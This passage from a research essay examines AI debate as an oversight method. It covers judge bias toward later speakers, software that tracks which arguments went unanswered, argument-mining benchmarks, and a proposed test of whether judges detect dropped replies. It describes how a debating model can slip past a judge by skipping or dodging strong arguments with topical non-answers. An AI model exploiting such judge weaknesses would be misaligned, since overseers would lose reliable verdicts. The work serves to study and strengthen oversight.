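*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. Four models debated each other in three turns of about 200 words, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. When the debaters alternated, the judge significantly favored the second speaker, who gets an extra chance to attack and can't be refuted at the end. The questions had no agreed answers, so the study can't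 show whether this bias made verdicts less accurate. In the detective-story debates described earlier, by contrast, human judges usually chose the first speaker.

Researchers can partly correct for order. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues presented each simultaneous debate in both orders, which doubled the number of debates to judge. With alternating turns, they would have had to run a new debate with the speaking order reversed, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers.

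Adding rounds alone is unlikely to help much. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of turns had little effect on results across nine sets of questions. However, the debaters were not trained to win, so they may have had less reason to hold arguments back or avoid difficult ones.

A simpler option is to keep simultaneous turns but reserve the last turn for replies to arguments already made, much as debating contests limit new arguments at the end. B could still ignore the rollback in the last turn, but A would have had to raise it earlier, so the judge would know that B had seen it and had a turn to answer it.

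## Keeping a record of which arguments were answered

Researchers can also leave the rules of a debate alone and give the judge better notes. Software could fill in the flow, the columns in which competitive debaters track arguments and replies, in four steps:

1. Split each speech into separate arguments.
2. Match each argument with anything the opponent wrote that might answer it.
3. Mark the argument as answered, partly answered, conceded or unanswered.
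4. Estimate how much each gap matters to the verdict.

For the outage debate, the record might look like this:

| A's argument | B's words in reply | Mark | Odds for A if B also refuted this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling the change back ended the outage | None | Unanswered | 4:1 (80%) |
| The outage began minutes after the change | None | Unanswered | 10:1 (91%) |
| An engineer recalls a similar fault | The engineer is going by memory and can't say when the fault happened | Answered | Already refuted |

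The last column uses the earlier likelihood ratios and gives B full credit for the objection to the engineer's memory, which leaves the odds at 40:1. The rollback is the bigger gap in B's rebuttal. A judge who knows nothing about servers can check B's words against the transcript but can't check the odds, so the software should keep its estimates separate from its marks for which arguments were answered.

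Researchers who study peer review build similar tables, with a reviewer's criticisms in place of A's arguments. The prompt in *ActReview* (2026) has a model copy the shortest passage of the authors' rebuttal that responds to each criticism, or write "No Response," and add a confidence score. *RbtAct* (2026) requires a line for every criticism and rules out shortcuts such as "Similar to above," so a reply that covers several criticisms appears in full beside each of them. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) has a model first decide whether the authors answered a point and, only if they did, record whether they conceded it, rejected it or played down its importance, so conceded points are recorded separately from unanswered ones.

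### A false alarm and a miss

Suppose B had made the earlier point about the slow monitoring clock, which answers both the timing and rollback arguments. Software that matches each reply to only one argument would match this one to the timing argument and mark the rollback argument unanswered. The judge might then penalize B for ignoring an argument that B had answered.

Suppose B had written, "The rollback was a hasty decision. The engineers skipped the usual approval, and customers lost a feature they had been waiting for." All of this could be true, but none of it is a reason to doubt that the rollback ended the outage. Software that matches replies to arguments by topic would still mark the argument answered. That could be worse than having no record, because a judge who trusts the mark will stop looking for a real answer.

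The software should instead apply the earlier test for a reply and record, in one sentence, the reason the passage gives for discounting the argument. This is easy for the slow clock, where the reason is that A doesn't really know when the outage ended. There is nothing to record for the hasty decision, because the passage gives no reason for discounting that argument.

### IBM's research on rebuttal

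IBM worked on the first two steps for Project Debater, a system that debated people live. Before replying, the system had to work out what its opponent had argued in a speech of several minutes. Speech transcripts contain false starts and errors, which make them awkward to quote. Lavee, Orbach and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Effective Rebuttal*, therefore automatically collected short claims on each topic from a large archive of news articles, then looked for those claims in the speeches.

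Crowd workers checked 400 speeches against these claims, for a total of 4,882 speech-claim pairs. By majority vote, the speaker had made the claim in 34.7% of the pairs but had stated it explicitly in only 5.6%, so about five out of six of the claims that speakers made were implicit. For example, one speaker implied that compulsory voting is undemocratic by arguing that people have a right not to vote.

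The workers often disagreed about whether a speaker had made a claim at all (kappa of 0.44). Software did poorly on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Two trained classifiers scored no higher than 0.57, and a simpler measure of similarity scored above 0.62.

In *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal*, Orbach, Bilu and colleagues (2019) prepared rebuttals in advance to claims that come up on many topics. An experienced debater wrote the claims and rebuttals, and the researchers edited them into 55 pairs. One claim is that a policy is good for the economy. Its rebuttal is that the economy can't be the only consideration, and that in this case the harms outweigh any benefits.

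Annotators compared 200 speeches with the general claims that suited each topic. Speakers had made 41% of these claims, 7% explicitly and 34% implicitly, and every speech contained at least one. The system would therefore nearly always have something to rebut if it could recognize the claims. This ability was hard to test because a program that ignored the speech and picked the claim speakers made most often did surprisingly well.

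The researchers intended the system to answer only some arguments. IBM used a more elaborate version in Project Debater's live debate against the debating champion Harish Natarajan. Relying on prepared replies was a sensible way to produce a relevant response on almost any topic, but it can easily leave an opponent's strongest argument unanswered, especially one specific to the topic. The rebuttal about the economy also names no harms, so the judge has nothing to weigh against the benefits.

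In 2020, Orbach and colleagues tested software on the task described earlier, picking out which of several speeches responded to a given one. The best of nine methods compared the words in the two speeches and was right 51% of the time. Guessing would have been right 31% of the time, while crowd workers were right 49% of the time and experts 86%. The best method was right 80% of the time when the response was explicit but only 41% when it was implicit.

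The researchers examined a few of the worst errors made by another of the methods. It had picked speeches that shared a theme with the original speech, but some of them didn't oppose its argument. For instance, one speech might discuss the rights of a disenfranchised group and the other the practical outcomes for that group. Software would make the same mistake with B's complaint about the hasty rollback.

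### Current results on matching and marking

Language models have replaced these methods, but the models tested still make many matching errors. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) gave 14 open models pairs of texts on the same subject, such as two reviews of a paper, and asked them to extract all the pairs of passages that agreed, all the pairs that conflicted, and all the passages with no counterpart in the other text. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, had an F1 score of 61% on agreements, 49% on conflicts and more than 75% on passages with no counterpart.

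The last figure may overstate how well models find unanswered arguments. About two-thirds of the labeled passages had no counterpart, so a model could score well by listing nearly every passage. That wouldn't work in a debate where B answers most of A's arguments. Conflict is also narrower than reply, because B can answer an argument without contradicting it, for example by accepting the timing and arguing that other evidence outweighs it.

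Even small models were much better at recognizing whether two passages agreed or conflicted when Hossain and Karmaker supplied the pairs of passages. The models' main difficulty was finding the pairs. Software can avoid some of this difficulty by checking every combination. If A makes three arguments and B writes ten sentences, there are only 30. The software would still need to read B's whole speech, because a reply may be spread over several sentences.

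Specialized training also helped a model with 8 billion parameters gain roughly 15 to 28 points and overtake some models about four times its size. The largest model in the study had only 35 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off built-in reasoning, so the best current models may do considerably better.

*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates. The models had to classify whether one argument in each pair attacked the other, supported it or did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final human labels 74% of the time. Human coders agreed with each other 76.6% of the time, so some of the model's apparent errors may be matters of opinion. More precise instructions for the coders might reduce these disagreements,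 but a stronger model can't.

Cunningham and colleagues let an argument attack only earlier arguments. This prevents some absurd matches, but it would miss any answer B gives in advance.

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) found that when researchers asked a model which arguments attacked which, it often relied on superficial similarities in wording. About 18% of the attacks it reported were between arguments by the same speaker. A method that also used the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers reduced this to 7%. Debate software records who wrote each argument, so it could discard these errors automatically, but it has no equally simple way to catch a wrongly reported attack between opponents.

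For the third step, the closest scored results come from research on evasive politicians. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) explains that researchers first split a multi-part question into single questions, so that each label applies to only one. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* combined several language models and averaged an F1 score of 80% across the three broad categories but 59% across the nine detailed ones. The 59% score is more relevant here because a debate record needs the detailed categories.

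Rebuttal Bench, a test in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), is closer to what a debate record needs. A model reads a reviewer's comments and the authors' rebuttal, then marks each concern resolved, partially resolved, not resolved or deflected. The test includes fluent rebuttals that don't settle the concern, such as ones that report a weaker experiment than the reviewer requested. In several cases the reviewer later says they are satisfied, but the instructions forbid the model from treating this as proof that the concern was resolved. Debate software needs a similar rule, because a debater who never complains about an opponent's answer may not have noticed that it was irrelevant.

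Errors also accumulate from step to step. If software gets each of the first three steps right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 51% (0.8³) of the rows in the record will be right on all three.

### Systems that already keep track

In *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a model judged debates one speech at a time. It stored its analysis of each speech and consulted the stored analyses when it read the next one. It did this separately for arguments, sources, language and, in tournament debates, clash. At the end it picked a winner from the stored analyses.

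Debatrix, using a version of ChatGPT, picked a winning team 52% of the time on 22 tournament debates with four teams each. GPT-4 did so 35% of the time when it read each transcript in one go. Choosing a team at random would succeed 43% of the time, because sixteen of the debates had two winners and either counted as correct. Always choosing the first opposition team would succeed 73% of the time.

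GPT-4 did badly because it always chose one of the two teams that spoke later. It chose the team with the final speech in 56 of 66 trials. Liang and colleagues suspect that the last speaker seems more convincing because nobody gets to refute them. A record showing which arguments came too late for a reply might reduce this bias.

The running memory wasn't enough by itself, since reading speech by speech without the separate analyses scored only 30%. Liang and colleagues also scored Debatrix only on its verdicts, so their results don't show whether its notes recorded unanswered arguments. In their experiments, later steps used the notes on earlier speeches, not the speeches themselves, so if the notes on A's speech left out the rollback, the judge couldn't detect that B hadn't answered it.

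*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* uses a more direct judge prompt, which instructs the judge to note each dropped argument, rate its strength "as if it had not been dropped," and then consider whether the silence weakens the other side. This order is sensible because it separates the support A gave for the rollback argument from what the judge infers from B's silence.

Nobody has shown that this prompt improves detection, either. The researchers didn't compare it with a prompt that lacked the instruction. Their six judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of the 60 debates. The opposition won 71.7% of the debates, although the researchers had tried to choose balanced topics. The researchers decided not to rely on the verdicts.

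Two other systems track arguments to help a debater instead of a judge. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed to answer every argument in the preceding speech. A model judge gave it 17 wins in 20 debates against cases written by people, but the win rate doesn't measure how often it answered every argument.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, built something closer to an automatic flow. After each speech, their software adds new claims to a tree and changes a claim's label from "proposed" to "attacked" if the opponent attacks it. Without the tree, the debater lost track of points. Listeners rated the full system's individual speeches as more persuasive, on average, than a rival system's, but the researchers didn't report how accurate the tree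 was.

With the tree, the debater also behaved more like human experts, who don't answer every point in the last speech but remind the audience of their own earlier claims and steer the debate toward issues they prefer. A good record can therefore help a debater rebut selectively, which is a reason to give the record to the judge and both debaters, so that A can also see what B has skipped.

### Measuring whether a judge notices

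To find out whether a record or a prompt helps, researchers need debates in which they know exactly which replies are missing. They could take transcripts in which B answers all of A's arguments and make three versions of each:

- The transcript with nothing removed.
- The same transcript without B's answer to A's weakest argument.
- The same transcript without B's answer to A's strongest argument.

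People who know the subject would rank A's arguments beforehand. The rest of the procedure would follow the deletion test proposed earlier. Each judge would read one version of a debate, give a probability that A's answer is correct, and list any arguments that were not answered.

Suppose B's answers reduce the likelihood ratio of the rollback from 10 to 2, that of the timing from 4 to 2 and that of the recollection from 1.5 to 1. B also points out that two regions that never received the change failed in the same minute, which has a ratio of 1/8. Starting from even odds, a judge who weighs all this correctly and infers nothing from silence would reach these results:

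| Answer removed | Odds for A's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 2 × 1 × 1/8 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Recollection (weakest) | 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 1/8 = 0.75 | 43% |
| Rollback (strongest) | 10 × 2 × 1 × 1/8 = 2.5 | 71% |

Only the missing answer about the rollback should change who wins.

The detection rate is the share of removed answers that judges name, counted separately for the strongest and weakest arguments. It means little without the false alarm rate, the share of complete transcripts in which judges report a missing reply. A judge who always wrote that B had ignored the rollback would detect every such omission but also raise a false alarm on every complete transcript. Some of B's answers in the complete transcripts should be grouped or implicit, because otherwise false alarms will look rarer in the test than they would be in real debates.

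A judge with perfect scores on both measures could still decide badly, so researchers also need to measure the change of verdict, which is how far the probability moves from its value for the complete transcript. One judge might correctly name the missing answer about the rollback and still give A's answer 33%. This seems possible because De Wynter and Yuan's models often gave verdicts that didn't follow from their own assessments. Another judge might move to 71% whichever answer was missing, which would be right for the rollback but a large overreaction for the engineer's recollection. Researchers would see the difference only by removing both kinds of answer.

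The change of verdict doesn't show that the judge noticed the missing answer. A judge can move from 33% to 71% just because the rollback argument looks more convincing when no objection follows it. That judge would reach the right verdict but couldn't report that B had avoided the argument, so researchers couldn't use the judge's reports to penalize B in training.

To test the software, researchers would give its record to half of the judges and compare their scores with the other judges' scores. A few of the records should contain a deliberate mistake, such as marking the rollback "answered" when B never mentioned it, to show whether judges check the record or trust it. The experiment would have to be fairly large. With 100 debates in each version, each judged once, a detection rate of 50% would be uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. Halving that uncertainty would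 take 400 debates in each version.
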